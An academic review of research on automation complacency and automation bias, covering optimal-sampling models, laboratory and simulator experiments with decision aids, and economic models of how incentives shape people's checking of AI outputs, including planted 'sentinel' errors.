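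The most serious objection, which Sheridan's model answers, is that the sampling theorem leaves out cost and value. It requires equally many looks at two gauges that move equally fast, even if one shows the cabin temperature and the other the fuel. The theorem also leaves out reliability, which is a worse problem for Moray's argument. How often an operator must look to catch a ten-second fault depends on the fault's duration, not on whether such faults occur every hour or once a year. The sampling theorem therefore cannot support the claim that a reliable system needs few looks, because that claim requires a model that includes costs.

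### An optimum for the standard laboratory task

Bagheri and Jamieson worked out an optimum for the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a simple flight simulation used in many complacency experiments. The participant must simultaneously keep an aircraft inside a rectangle with a joystick, keep two fuel tanks between 2,000 and 3,000 gallons by controlling eight pumps, and watch four engine gauges. Automation corrects most abnormal gauge readings. When it fails to correct one, the participant has ten seconds to do so before the gauge resets itself and the computer records a miss. Participants do not learn of their misses.

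The researchers had already repeated a well-known 1993 complacency experiment with this task, adding an eye tracker that recorded gaze 30 times a second. Each of the 24 participants worked for two hours, in twelve ten-minute blocks with 16 gauge malfunctions per block. For one group, the automation corrected 87.5 per cent of the malfunctions in every block, leaving two failures. For another, it corrected 56.25 per cent, leaving seven. For two further groups, it alternated between these levels. The group with constant, highly reliable automation detected the smallest share of failures and looked at the gauges least. The eye-tracking data alone were not enough to determine whether this group looked too little.

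To answer it, Bagheri and Jamieson gave each task a penalty that falls from 1 to 0 as the participant looks at it more often. For the gauges, the penalty is the share of automation failures missed. For the other two tasks, it is the share of time the aircraft is outside the rectangle or the fuel is outside its limits. The three penalties count equally because the experimenters had told participants the tasks were equally important. Bagheri and Jamieson estimated how quickly each penalty falls by having a few people look at a single task in time with a metronome and measuring how well they did. Assuming each look takes one second, they then searched for the division of looks among the tasks with the lowest total penalty.

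The optimal strategy was to look at the gauges every 4.3 seconds, the aircraft every 1.5 seconds and the fuel display every 8.5 seconds. This gives the gauges about 23 per cent of looks, the aircraft 65 per cent and the fuel display 12 per cent. These shares hardly changed with the reliability of the automation. The gauges' share was 23.2 per cent with the more reliable automation and 22.8 per cent with the less reliable.

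By this standard, the group with constant, highly reliable automation divided its attention less efficiently than any other group, and the difference came from how it monitored the gauges. The groups whose automation varied did not differ significantly from the optimum on the gauges. Participants in every group looked at the aircraft too rarely and at the fuel too often. In Moray's terms, they were complacent about the aircraft and sceptical about the fuel. Neither task was automated, so these labels describe how people divide their attention and need not reflect trust in a machine.

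The group with reliable automation became less efficient at monitoring the gauges during the first three blocks and more efficient after that. By the eighth block its efficiency was comparable to the other groups' and moving towards the optimum. Bagheri and Jamieson thought this counted against complacency, which is supposed to grow as people spend longer with a reliable machine.

Bagheri and Jamieson's conclusion is more generous to the participants than Moray's definition, under which people who look less often than the optimum are complacent even if they later improve. They acknowledged that this reading was possible. The evidence of improvement is also fairly weak. Each group had only six people, the change in overall cost across blocks was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), and costs fell in every group. The group's detection of failures still lagged when its looking had nearly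 caught up, so something besides the number of looks must have mattered, perhaps how readily people recognised a failure that they seldom saw.

The optimum is approximate. The data came from only five people for the aircraft task and three for the fuel task, where results varied widely with each person's strategy. The model assumes evenly spaced looks and ignores the extra looks people take after they adjust a control. It also assumes that participants never look away from the displays, though they had to look at the keyboard. Bagheri and Jamieson therefore treated the optimum as a reference for comparing strategies and did not expect anyone to achieve it. These approximations make a small shortfall uninformative, but they do not explain why one group fell further short than others who used the same keyboard.

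### Why reliability dropped out of the optimum

Moray's argument implies that people should look less at more reliable automation, yet Bagheri and Jamieson's optimum is practically the same at both levels of reliability, largely because of how they counted misses. They penalized the share of failures missed, so missing both failures in a reliable block counts as much as missing all seven in an unreliable one. Each failure of the reliable automation therefore counts three and a half times as much. This exactly cancels the effect of those failures being three and a half times as rare, which Moray's argument depends on.

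Either way of counting can be reasonable. Participants who are told that three tasks are equally important may well conclude that completely ignoring the gauges is as bad as letting the aircraft wander, however few failures occur. But if a failure represents an engine fire, it does the same damage whether it is one of two or one of seven, so the expected-value calculation should count each fire. The instructions did not specify which way to count, so two participants could have followed them and still aimed for different optima.

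But counting failures individually might not have changed the optimum much. Bagheri and Jamieson found that the three tasks barely compete, since a person who divided looks optimally could do nearly perfectly on all of them. Such a person would catch almost all the malfunctions even without the automation, so Bagheri and Jamieson doubted that the gauges needed automating at all. In the simple model at the start of this section, making faults three and a half times as rare multiplies the optimal share of misses by three and a half, for example from 2 per cent to 7 per cent. Moray's argument would therefore justify a few more misses at the higher reliability, but not a large drop in detection.

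The argument is stronger when checking takes more effort. In the laboratory task, someone who looks at the gauges unnecessarily misses only what happens on the other displays during that second, and the model includes no further penalty for wasted looks. Each check takes far more effort for a doctor who has to reopen a patient's record or an engineer who has to walk to a pump.

Participants also had little chance to learn that looking was worthwhile. Both groups needed to look equally often to catch the same share of failures, but in a block where they caught every failure, the group with the less reliable automation made seven detections and the other group made two. Bagheri and Jamieson cite an older idea from vigilance research that each detection rewards the observer for looking and so encourages more looking. They suggest that less reliable automation might produce better monitoring.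 This could explain why people look less at reliable machines even if they never work out how often they should look, and the effect would occur whether or not looking less was optimal.

### Rational adaptation in later models

Jokinen and colleagues used a learning algorithm to find the best way for a simulated driver to divide attention between keeping a car in its lane and searching for an item on a dashboard screen. The driver becomes less certain of the car's position while looking at the screen, and the search stops while the driver looks at the road. The algorithm learns how long glances should last by trying out sequences of actions, with rewards for finding items and penalties for leaving the lane, and settles on the policy with the highest total reward over the long run. When the researchers compared the results with people in a driving simulator, the model correctly predicted how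 speed and the difficulty of the search affected glances, lane position and the time taken.

This strategy is optimal for a simulated driver that needs time to move its eyes, can take in only one item at a time, and sees the world incompletely. Such a model addresses several objections to the sampling theorem because it includes the value of each task, the time lost in switching, and uncertainty that changes with conditions. It also supports the general idea behind Moray's argument, that people who look away from something important may be dividing limited attention sensibly.

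But the best policy depends on the rewards. As Jokinen and colleagues note, a modeller who gives more weight to the search task may get a driver who finds items faster but drives less safely. That driver is still optimal by the model's standard, and so would count as eutactic. A researcher who chose the weights afterwards to fit what people did could make almost any pattern of looking appear rational, so the weights, including the weight given to a crash, also need to be set in advance.

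## The view that complacency is a real failing

Parasuraman, Manzey and their colleagues agree with Moray that attention is limited, and they use this to explain complacency. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, complacency arises when a person's manual tasks compete with an automated task for attention. The person concentrates on the manual tasks, checks the automation less often than the job requires, and misses its failures or notices them late. This happens to both experts and beginners, and simple practice does not prevent it.

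Moray could accept most of that description. The disagreement is over whether people who check less are making a reasonable trade-off. Parasuraman and Manzey think attention drifts away from automation that seems to be working, without the person deciding how much checking is enough. To establish this, an experiment has to show that people miss failures they could have caught, and that these misses don't simply result from a sensible policy about how often to check. The early experiments gave much stronger evidence for the first point than for the second.

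### Constant and changing reliability

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) brought the study of complacency into the laboratory. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions on an early version of the flight simulation that Bagheri and Jamieson later used, with the same three tasks. The automatic routine on the engine gauges corrected either 87.5 or 56.25 per cent of malfunctions. This rate stayed constant for some participants and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

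Participants using automation of constant reliability caught 33 per cent of its failures, while those using automation of changing reliability caught 82 per cent. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. In a further experiment, participants had only the gauges to monitor and caught nearly every failure, whatever the automation's reliability.

That last result shows that the failures were easy enough to see. It does not count against Moray, because an operator with nothing else to do loses nothing by looking, and under the expected-value model such an operator should also look all the time. The comparison between constant and changing automation is harder for him to explain. Over time, the changing automation failed at about the average rate of the two constant kinds, so people who set their rate of looking by the average number of failures should have done about equally well with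 constant and changing automation. If the two constant groups were the same size, their average detection rate of 33 per cent means that neither can have caught more than 66 per cent. The group whose automation left more than 40 per cent of malfunctions uncorrected therefore still did clearly worse than the group whose automation kept changing, and high reliability cannot excuse this because their automation was not highly reliable.

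One possible defence is that changing reliability is a good reason to keep looking, because the recent past is then a poor guide to the next ten minutes. This would explain why the people with changing automation did well, but not why those with constantly poor automation did badly. However, when Bagheri and Jamieson repeated the experiment with an eye tracker, the people with constant, highly reliable automation did worst, which fits Moray's argument better.

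Several failures every ten minutes is also far more than most operators of real equipment will ever see. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) therefore studied how well people monitor automation for a single failure. *Experimental Investigation of Relationship between Complacency and Tendency to Use Automation System* (Maehigashi, Miwa and colleagues, 2012) reports their finding that vigilance declined more over time when people had more to do. A single failure is more realistic, but it makes a miss harder to blame on the operator, because someone who has watched a machine work perfectly up to that moment has little evidence that it needs watching. Even the best checking policy will miss the largest share of faults when faults are rare.

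The effect of workload is also less dependable than the 1993 results suggest. Maehigashi and colleagues had 35 students search for letters moving down a screen while an automatic controller steered a circle along a line on the same screen. Occasionally the controller stopped working and the student had to take over. Quadrupling the number of letters barely changed the average response time to a sudden stop, which was 1.14 seconds with few letters and 1.05 seconds with many. The students hardly ever missed a target letter, so the search may have been too easy to compete for attention. With many letters and a sudden stop, students who had preferred manual control in an earlier task tended to respond more slowly. One would expect them to respond faster if slow reactions came from liking automation too much. The correlation was moderately strong, at about 0.5, but it appeared in only one of the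 four conditions.

*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) offers one account of how complacency could develop. It simulates an operator with a network of simple linked units, and reproduces the basic complacency effect, the benefit of changing reliability, the effect of task complexity, and the recovery in monitoring when the automation occasionally hands back control. In networks of this kind, behaviour comes from connections that experience strengthens or weakens, so the explanation doesn't require the operator to calculate anything. But habits learned this way can be good or bad, so a successful model of the mechanism doesn't settle whether the operator monitors too little.

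### Professionals who did better without the aid

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced, fully qualified air traffic controllers in a simulation of Free Flight, a proposed system in which pilots and controllers would share decisions about routes. The controllers had an aid that detected conflicts between aircraft. When the aid was reliable, they performed better and reported a lower workload. When it was imperfect, they were worse at detecting one particular conflict than with no aid. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that the controllers' eye movements linked these misses to fewer looks at the radar display.

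Pilots showed a similar pattern in an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder on ice forming in flight, described in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012). One aid told pilots whether the ice was on the wing or the tailplane, and another also recommended what to do about it. Both helped considerably when they were right. When they were wrong, pilots who had them did worse than pilots without an aid, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted the advice, and the aid that recommended actions reduced performance more.

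These studies compare people's performance with the aid to their performance without it, which requires no estimate of the time and attention a check takes. If controllers can detect a conflict unaided but miss it with the aid, they have certainly lost something. But the comparison covers only the cases that the aid got wrong. Anyone who relies on an aid at all will do worse on its errors than someone who ignores it, just as a driver who follows a navigation system will take some wrong turnings that a driver with a map would not. Whether the controllers relied on the aid too much depends on how those losses compare with what they gained on every other conflict.

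### Trainees who were told to check

Moray's demand for an optimum led a group at the Berlin Institute of Technology to design experiments that measured checking directly. Their participants, mostly engineering students, ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system that controlled itself until something broke, such as a valve that leaked or stuck. An alarm then came on and an automated aid gave a diagnosis. The participant could accept the diagnosis and order the repair, or first check it against tank levels, gas flows and graphs. These readings stayed hidden until the participant clicked on them and disappeared again after ten seconds, so the computer recorded every look. Participants also had to write down the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared.

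The researchers worked out in advance which readings a person needed to verify each diagnosis. They scored each participant by the share of those readings he or she opened before ordering a repair. They told participants that the aid was reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check its diagnoses.

In an experiment the group published in 2008, some of the 24 trainees saw the aid give wrong diagnoses during training, while the others were only told that it might. Trainees who had seen wrong diagnoses checked more thoroughly afterwards, though this did not eliminate complacency. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis in the test, 21 per cent of participants followed it, and these errors were associated with little checking.

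*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, examined a different kind of failure, in which the aid does not raise the alarm. For half of the trainees, the aid missed two of the ten faults in training. In the test, it handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Only 18 per cent of the trainees who had experienced missed alarms failed to notice the fault in time, compared with 80 per cent of the others. After experiencing that miss, 22 per cent of the others failed to notice the next one.

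The same training had no effect on how well people checked diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60 per cent of the relevant readings, and 74 per cent of all participants followed a wrong diagnosis at the end. During the nine earlier faults, when the aid was right, those who later caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89 per cent of the relevant readings, while those who followed it had opened only 49 per cent. This is good evidence that checking less makes people more likely to be misled. The results also show that people can learn to distrust one function of a machine and go on trusting another, which is sensible if only one has failed but leaves them exposed if the other fails later.

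### Which readings people dropped

Manzey and colleagues used a stricter measure in two larger experiments, and on that measure people looked much more diligent. In the first experiment, 14 of the 56 participants worked without an aid. The others had one of three aids. The simplest only named the fault, another also listed the actions to take, and the most automated carried them out once the participant agreed. Each aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong.

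Manzey and colleagues distinguished readings that were relevant to a diagnosis from those a person needed in order to verify it. As the session went on, participants opened fewer of the relevant readings but kept opening about 93.5 per cent of the necessary ones, with no significant decline. The researchers describe this as a kind of optimisation, because people had learned which readings they could skip. A researcher who counted only the relevant readings would have seen checking fall steadily and might have called it growing complacency.

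Participants also checked less when a check took more work. They completed 97.6 per cent of the necessary steps when two readings were enough, 93.1 per cent when they needed three or four, and 91.1 per cent when they also had to intervene in the system and watch what happened. The expected-value model predicts this decline. People with the most automated aid were the most likely to skip the interventions, though they usually opened the readings. But this is an odd way to save effort, since the researchers included the interventions because the readings alone left two possible diagnoses. Someone who opens only the readings has done much of the work and may still not know whether the aid is right, so a score of 91 per cent can overstate how much protection the checking gave.

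Despite the high scores, 18 of the 42 people with an aid followed its wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 people without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly, so it was well within the participants' ability.

Over the whole period, however, the people with aids made fewer mistakes. Those without an aid got about 91 per cent of the other 18 faults right at the first attempt, which is about 1.6 errors each, and averaged another 0.07 errors on the critical fault. Those with an aid got almost all of the 18 right and averaged 0.43 errors on the critical fault. They made about a quarter as many errors in total, and they were faster. Most people would choose the aid if they had to choose, even though its single error looks alarming by itself.

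### Whether a rational strategy can be ruled out

The earlier Berlin researchers found that people's checking fell short of a normative model. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* therefore concludes that a rational strategy "can be ruled out" as an explanation.

The problem is the normative model. Manzey and colleagues say they defined "eutactic" sampling, a term taken from Moray, using a task analysis that identifies which readings a person must open to be certain about a diagnosis. Moray's optimum accounts for the time and effort of looking, but the task analysis does not. It treats complete verification as correct however long a check takes and however rarely the aid is wrong, so skipping any of those readings to save effort counts as complacency.

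A rough calculation suggests that checking every diagnosis in the 56-person experiment would have taken more time than it saved. The aid was wrong once in 19 diagnoses. A repair took 60 seconds, and after a wrong one the participant had to keep controlling the system by hand and find the real fault. If this wasted two minutes in total, accepting every diagnosis unchecked would lose an average of about 6.3 seconds per diagnosis. Participants spent a few seconds on each reading, so suppose a full check took ten seconds and always worked. Checking everything would then save time only if a wrong diagnosis wasted more than 190 seconds.

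Nobody would use that calculation to run a real spacecraft. If a wrong repair could suffocate the crew, the loss is far greater than 190 seconds, and every diagnosis deserves a full check. Whether the participants were at fault therefore depends on whether they should have acted on the stakes in the simulator or those in the spacecraft story.

Defenders of the Berlin experiments have a good reply. The researchers presented the task as life support, made fault-finding the primary task and gave participants an explicit instruction. In *Misuse of automation*, an earlier account of the second large experiment, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey report that they warned participants always to cross-check a diagnosis before confirming it. In a real control room, an employer or regulator, not the operators, normally judges how bad an accident would be and turns that judgement into a rule, partly because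 the operators may not know everything that depends on them. Operators who privately decide that the rule isn't worth following have failed at their job, even if their calculation is correct.

This reply justifies calling incomplete checking a failing, and it fits the 2010 definition, which allows "some standard" as well as an optimal value. It does not justify ruling out a rational strategy, because people can break a rule for sensible reasons and the rule may be too strict. The participants also had fairly weak reasons to be thorough. The researchers paid them a fixed sum for completing the study, €70 in the two larger experiments, and nobody's air supply was at risk. At the same time, they had to answer the icon as fast as possible, and an on-screen clock counted the seconds since each fault began. Other researchers have tried to strengthen the incentives for thoroughness by making people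 accountable for their decisions. Without stated weights for time and errors, the Berlin scores can measure only how far people departed from their instructions, not from the best policy.

Participants did not depart very far from the procedure in the larger experiments, either. "Complacent" seems a harsh description of someone who carries out more than nine tenths of a tedious procedure while doing two other jobs. Skipped readings alone would be rather weak evidence of a real failing.

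### Looking without taking in

The better evidence comes from people who checked everything and still missed the error. Of the 18 participants who followed the wrong diagnosis in the 56-person experiment, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Even if all 24 people who caught the error had also done a complete check, at least 31 per cent of complete checks (11 of 35) missed it. The same was true of about a fifth of those who followed the wrong diagnosis in the earlier experiment by Bahner and colleagues.

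While the aid was right, participants who would later catch its error spent about as long on each reading as those who would miss it. When the aid was wrong, those who caught the error slowed down, apparently because they had noticed that something did not fit, while the others kept to their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues concluded that the participants who missed the error were looking at the readings without taking them in.

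The researchers tested this idea in a second experiment with 88 participants, who all used the most automated aid and had passed a test in finding faults by hand. As soon as a participant accepted or rejected the critical wrong diagnosis, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked which readings the participant had opened and what those readings had shown.

Eleven people followed the wrong diagnosis. Six had skipped some of the necessary readings and five had opened them all. Of these five, only one could correctly report the evidence against the aid, and he could not clearly explain why he had followed it anyway. Three said the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, as it would have been if the aid were right, but it had been much lower. The fifth could not recall a critical relation between two readings, although the computer had recorded that this person opened both. Of the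 77 people who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall all the readings they had checked.

Opening a reading and taking nothing in is hard to explain as a way of saving effort. The catch rate d is then zero, so the check is wasted however short it is. People would do better to leave the reading closed or to spend another second or two on it.

One defence of such a look is that participants opened the readings to comply with the instruction, much as Bainbridge's operators kept their logs. This may well be a sensible way to satisfy a supervisor, but it strengthens the case for a real failing, because the supervisor wanted the error found.

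The other defence treats the look as a quick, imperfect test. Suppose a glance gives the right impression nine times in ten, and the participant believes the aid is wrong once in 100 diagnoses. In 1,000 diagnoses, ten will be wrong, and nine of those will look wrong. But 99 of the 990 correct diagnoses will look wrong too. So when a diagnosis looks wrong, the chance that it is wrong is only 9 in 108, or about 8 per cent. A sensible person could therefore notice a discrepancy and still think the aid was probably right.

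Such a person should look again. An 8 per cent chance of error is eight times the chance before the glance, and rechecking the reading would take only a few seconds. The people who caught the error spent longer on the readings, but those who missed it did not. If those who missed it were using glances as a quick test, either the test gave them no warning or they ignored it. Manzey and colleagues also say that the readings unequivocally contradicted the diagnosis, so a trained person should not have needed a long look to see the problem.

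False recall is even harder to explain as a way of saving attention. People who look less closely to save attention can know that they did so, and can say so. Three of these participants believed that they had seen a normal flow, so they thought they had verified the diagnosis. They would presumably have counted it as another time the aid was right. To choose a sensible amount of checking, a person needs at least a rough idea of how often a check works. Someone who mistakes a failed check for a successful one will overestimate both d and the aid's reliability.

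At most, false recall could be a side effect of a sensible habit. People may give routine readings little attention because the readings are nearly always normal, and then remember what they expected to see. Whether the habit is sensible overall depends on how often it leads them to miss an error. The experiment could not measure this, since it tested each person on only one or two wrong diagnoses.

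The recall evidence has other limits. It comes from very few people, and the researchers questioned them after they had accepted a diagnosis, so some may have worked out from it what the flow must have been. People who had noticed a contradiction also had a special reason to remember it, which could explain much of the difference in recall. The data on which readings people opened and how long they spent on them don't depend on memory, and are probably the more secure part of the finding.

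Another experiment found a similar result with a different task. According to Maehigashi and colleagues, Duley, Westerman, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) laid the automated display over the manual one so that people could see both at once. People still missed failures of the automation, so the effort of moving their eyes to another part of the screen cannot explain the misses.

Experiencing a failure of the aid seems to reduce this problem as well as skipped readings. In the 88-person experiment, half the participants met a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Two of these 44 followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the other 44. In the longer sessions, participants who had met an early failure opened 97.4 per cent of the necessary readings, against 92.0 per cent for the others. The early-failure group's trust recovered slowly as the aid went on giving correct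 diagnoses, but they did not go back to checking less. Whether people had seen five or 20 correct diagnoses before the critical one made no significant difference.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* states that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That is true if "prevent" means eliminate, but a fall from 20 per cent to under 5 per cent after a single bad experience is large. The fall is consistent with both sides of the dispute, because an early failure gives a rational checker evidence that errors happen and may also make an inattentive one pay attention.

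Moray's categories depend only on how often people look, so they also fail to account for people who look without taking in what they see. The 11 people in the 56-person experiment who opened every necessary reading still followed the wrong diagnosis. They scored 100 per cent on the researchers' scale, so by that measure they were perfectly eutactic.

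## The view that the fault lies in who bears the cost of errors

Moray and his critics disagree about how often a sensible person would check. Economists who have studied the problem point out that the answer depends on whose interests one considers, because the checker makes the effort while someone else usually bears most of the harm from a missed error.

Economists call this kind of problem moral hazard. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) describes its usual form, in which a worker does a job for someone who gets the benefit but cannot see how hard the worker is trying. The worker then has good reason to cut corners, and makes less effort than on a project of their own. This explanation does not depend on bias, fatigue or misplaced trust. Someone who accepts it can agree both with Moray that the checker is acting sensibly and with the complacency researchers that there is too little checking.

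### Effort and personal stakes

A small model shows how the conflict arises. Suppose the checker chooses an effort e between 0 and 1 for each output, and that e is also the catch rate, so half effort finds half the errors. Effort costs e²/2, which means that each further gain in the catch rate costs more than the last. An uncaught error costs the checker 10, perhaps through a lower bonus or a bad afternoon with the boss. If the aid's error rate is p, the checker's average cost per output is

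10 × p × (1 − e) + e²/2

This is lowest at e = 10p, or at full effort if 10p is more than 1. Suppose also that each uncaught error costs the employer 100.

| Aid's error rate | 10% | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker's effort | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Final error rate | 0 | 2.5% | 0.9% |
| Checker's average cost | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.095 |
| Employer's average loss from errors | 0 | 2.5 | 0.9 |

The checker always gains from a better aid, because the same effort would leave them suffering fewer errors, and they reduce effort only when that is better still for them. But the employer's loss rises from zero to 2.5 when a 95 per cent reliable aid replaces a 90 per cent reliable one, and even the 99 per cent reliable aid leaves the employer with more errors than the 90 per cent one. If the employer must also compensate the checker for effort, a better aid is better for the employer than the 90 per cent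 one only when its error rate is below about 0.53 per cent. An employer who could observe and set the checker's effort would require full effort with all three aids.

These results depend partly on the assumption that a checker who makes full effort catches every error. If no checker can catch more than 80 per cent of errors, the three final error rates are 2, 2.5 and 0.9 per cent. The employer still loses by moving from the first aid to the second, but the 99 per cent reliable aid is now the best of the three.

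The final error rate can rise even without a conflict of interest. Suppose the checker bore the whole loss of 100 from each error. If the aid's error rate fell from 1 to 0.5 per cent, they would cut their effort from full to half, and the final error rate would rise from 0 to 0.25 per cent. The average total cost would still fall, from 0.5 to 0.375, because the effort saved would be worth more than the extra errors. In the table, the employer is worse off because the checker treats each error as a loss of 10 when the employer loses 100.

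The same gap can exist between an employer and the public. If an error costs the employer 100 and everybody else 1,000, even an employer with complete control over its staff will arrange too little checking. But some checkers share the harm. A pilot is aboard the aircraft, and the Royal Majesty's officers were aboard the ship, so a small personal stake explains their behaviour less well than it explains a claims reviewer's.

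An employer can also lose because workers stop doing a task themselves. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, hand it to an AI unchecked, or hand it over and check the result. In its example, the worker succeeds 75 per cent of the time and the AI 65 per cent. A worker who finds the task laborious (a burden of 4 on the paper's scale) and cannot spot the AI's errors raises their own payoff from 0.5 to 3.1 by handing the task over, but lowers the institution's from 6.3 to 4.9. A worker who can catch about half of the AI's errors with moderate effort would hand the task over and check the result, which would raise the institution's payoff to about 8.1.

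Workers in this model never lose from access to AI, since they can always ignore it. Their best choice is to hand over either every task or none, unless the two options are exactly tied, so one worker may hand over everything while another of nearly equal ability hands over nothing.

### Why paying for accuracy becomes expensive

An employer might respond by paying the checker R for each output that is right in the end. Effort raises the chance of payment only when the aid has made an error, so a checker with no other stake in the result chooses e = p × R. To get half effort, the employer must pay 5 per correct output if the aid is 90 per cent reliable, 50 if it is 99 per cent reliable, and 500 if it is 99.9 per cent reliable.

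Most of this money rewards the checker for the aid's accuracy. With the 99 per cent reliable aid, a checker who makes half effort earns an average of 49.75 per output, and one who makes no effort earns 49.50. The employer therefore pays nearly 50 per output to give the checker an extra 0.25 for making the effort, which saves only 0.5 in errors. With the 90 per cent reliable aid, the same effort costs the employer 4.75 and saves 5, so it is barely worth paying for.

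Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School described this problem in 2025 and called it the human-AI contracting paradox. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary for managers, lists three ways a rational employer might respond: limit or delay the use of advanced AI, let it work alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI because it keeps people more engaged. The employer in the table above would have the same reason to prefer the 90 per cent reliable aid, although that choice sounds perverse. The summary also recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people can save their effort for the weak spots.

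Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, proved more general versions of the result. If pay is linear in the number of correct outputs and workers are risk-neutral, the expected payment needed to sustain any given effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the error rate. Random spot checks don't help, because an employer who inspects one output in ten must offer ten times as much for each one found correct. Under more elaborate rules, such as a bonus for reaching a target or for agreeing with other reviewers, the expected payment to risk-neutral workers must still grow without limit as p falls, at least in proportion to log(1/p). This minimum grows much more slowly, since a fall in the error rate from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent multiplies 1/p by a hundred but only doubles log(1/p). The payment actually needed may be higher.

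The theorems assume that pay cannot be negative. If an employer could fine the checker 50 for each uncaught error of the 99 per cent reliable aid, the employer would also get half effort, and the fines would average only 0.25 per output. But each fine would be 400 times the cost of the checker's effort on one output, and few workers would accept such terms.

The proof for general pay rules also requires a single rule, covering a fixed number of outputs, to sustain effort at every error rate. An employer who knows the error rate can do better by rewarding long runs without errors. With the 99 per cent reliable aid, paying 100 for each error-free run of 100 outputs is enough to make full effort the checker's best choice. This costs 1 per output, about a hundredth of what pay for each correct output would cost. With a 99.9 per cent reliable aid, paying 1,000 for each error-free run of 1,000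 outputs has the same effect at the same average cost. But the employer has to know whether every output in the run was right, which means finding the rare errors that the checker was supposed to find. A checker who realises that an error has slipped through also has no reason to make an effort until the next run begins.

Some employers may stop paying for careful work. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, assume that AI saves more effort on passable work than on careful work. Suppose careful work always succeeds, passable work succeeds 80 per cent of the time, a success is worth 20 to the firm, and the worker could get 5 elsewhere. If the effort of careful work costs the worker 4 and that of passable work costs 2, the firm must pay 10 for a success to make careful work worthwhile for the worker. The firm then earns 10, and the worker gets 6 after subtracting the cost of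 effort.

Now suppose AI reduces the two effort costs to 3.8 and 1.2. Cutting corners becomes more tempting, so the firm would have to pay 13 to get careful work. It does better to pay a flat 6.2 for passable work. That leaves the firm with 9.8 and the worker with 5, so both are worse off than they were without AI. Fahn and colleagues find that workers who can adopt AI on their own will do so even when this is the outcome.

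### Planted errors as an incentive

Yin and colleagues propose a remedy that they call sentinel auditing. The employer deliberately puts errors into a small share ρ of the aid's outputs and pays a bonus b each time the checker corrects one. The checker knows how common these sentinel tasks are, but not which outputs they are. Effort now earns money with probability ρ, which the employer chooses, so the aid's own error rate drops out. In the effort model, the checker chooses

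e = ρ × b

If the employer plants errors in 5 per cent of outputs and pays 10 for each correction, the checker works at half effort whether the aid is wrong once in 100 outputs or once in 10,000. The bonuses average 0.25 per output, compared with nearly 50 when the checker is paid for accuracy and the aid is 99 per cent reliable.

In effect, the employer makes the aid less reliable, as in Bastani and Cachon's third response, but knows where the extra errors are and can remove any that the checker misses. The scheme also rewards people for finding errors rather than for just carrying out checks, so it would have paid nothing to the Berlin participants who opened every reading and still followed the wrong diagnosis.

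With sentinel tasks, the bonuses needed to sustain a given level of effort do not rise as the aid improves, but that effort saves the employer less. With an employer's stake of 100, half effort on the 99 per cent reliable aid saves 0.5 per output and costs 0.25 in bonuses. On a 99.9 per cent reliable aid, it saves only 0.05 for the same bonuses. Sustaining effort e costs e² in bonuses, so the employer's best choice is e = 50p, where p is the aid's error rate, even before counting the cost of planting errors. As the aid improves, the employer should therefore plant fewer errors or pay smaller bonuses, and accept that the checker will miss a larger share of the aid's errors.

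Yin and colleagues tested the scheme in simulations where human reviewers helped to estimate opinions from an election survey. Combined with a method for choosing which items to review, the scheme reduced the budget needed for a given precision by about 80 per cent. The simulated reviewers responded to incentives exactly as the theory assumes, so the saving is an estimate of what the scheme could achieve if real people did the same.

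Real people may learn to recognise the planted errors. If they can recognise them at a glance, they will collect the bonuses and make no effort on anything else. Partial recognition weakens the incentive in proportion. A checker who thinks that an ordinary output has a 4 per cent chance of containing a planted error, when the true share is 5 per cent, makes an effort of 0.4 instead of 0.5.

How easily people recognise planted errors depends on where the errors come from. An employer can easily alter correct outputs on a large scale, but the alterations may not resemble the aid's own mistakes. If the outputs are numbers, a careful checker might rightly accept a small alteration, while a large one is obvious. The employer can instead reuse mistakes that earlier checkers corrected. These look natural, but a very reliable aid makes few of them. Because someone has already caught them once, they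 may also be easier to find than the mistakes that slip through.

Yin and colleagues argue that unnatural errors matter less when finding an error takes much more work than correcting it. A proofreader has to read the whole text to find a planted mistake, and the same reading should reveal the real ones. That is reasonable if both kinds of mistake are found in the same way, but they may not be. The Berlin trainees who had learned that their aid could miss faults did not check its diagnoses any more closely. If a firm plants misspelt names, its proofreaders may check names very well but check little else.

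### An experiment with different kinds of pay

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, tested whether pay affects how much people rely on an AI. They began with a person who can either accept the AI's answer or work out their own. Let P_AI and P_H be the probabilities that the AI and the person are right. The person gains γ for a right answer, loses β for a wrong one, and spends effort worth λ on working it out. It is then rational to accept the AI's answer whenever

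P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

Suppose a person would be right 80 per cent of the time, the reward and the penalty are 10 each, and the effort costs 2. This person should accept the answer of any AI that is right at least 70 per cent of the time. Even if they know the AI is less accurate than they are, they can do better by deferring to it. An employer who cares only about accuracy would call this over-reliance. A bonus of λ / P_H for correct independent answers, here 2.5, would raise the threshold to 80 per cent, which is what the employer wants.

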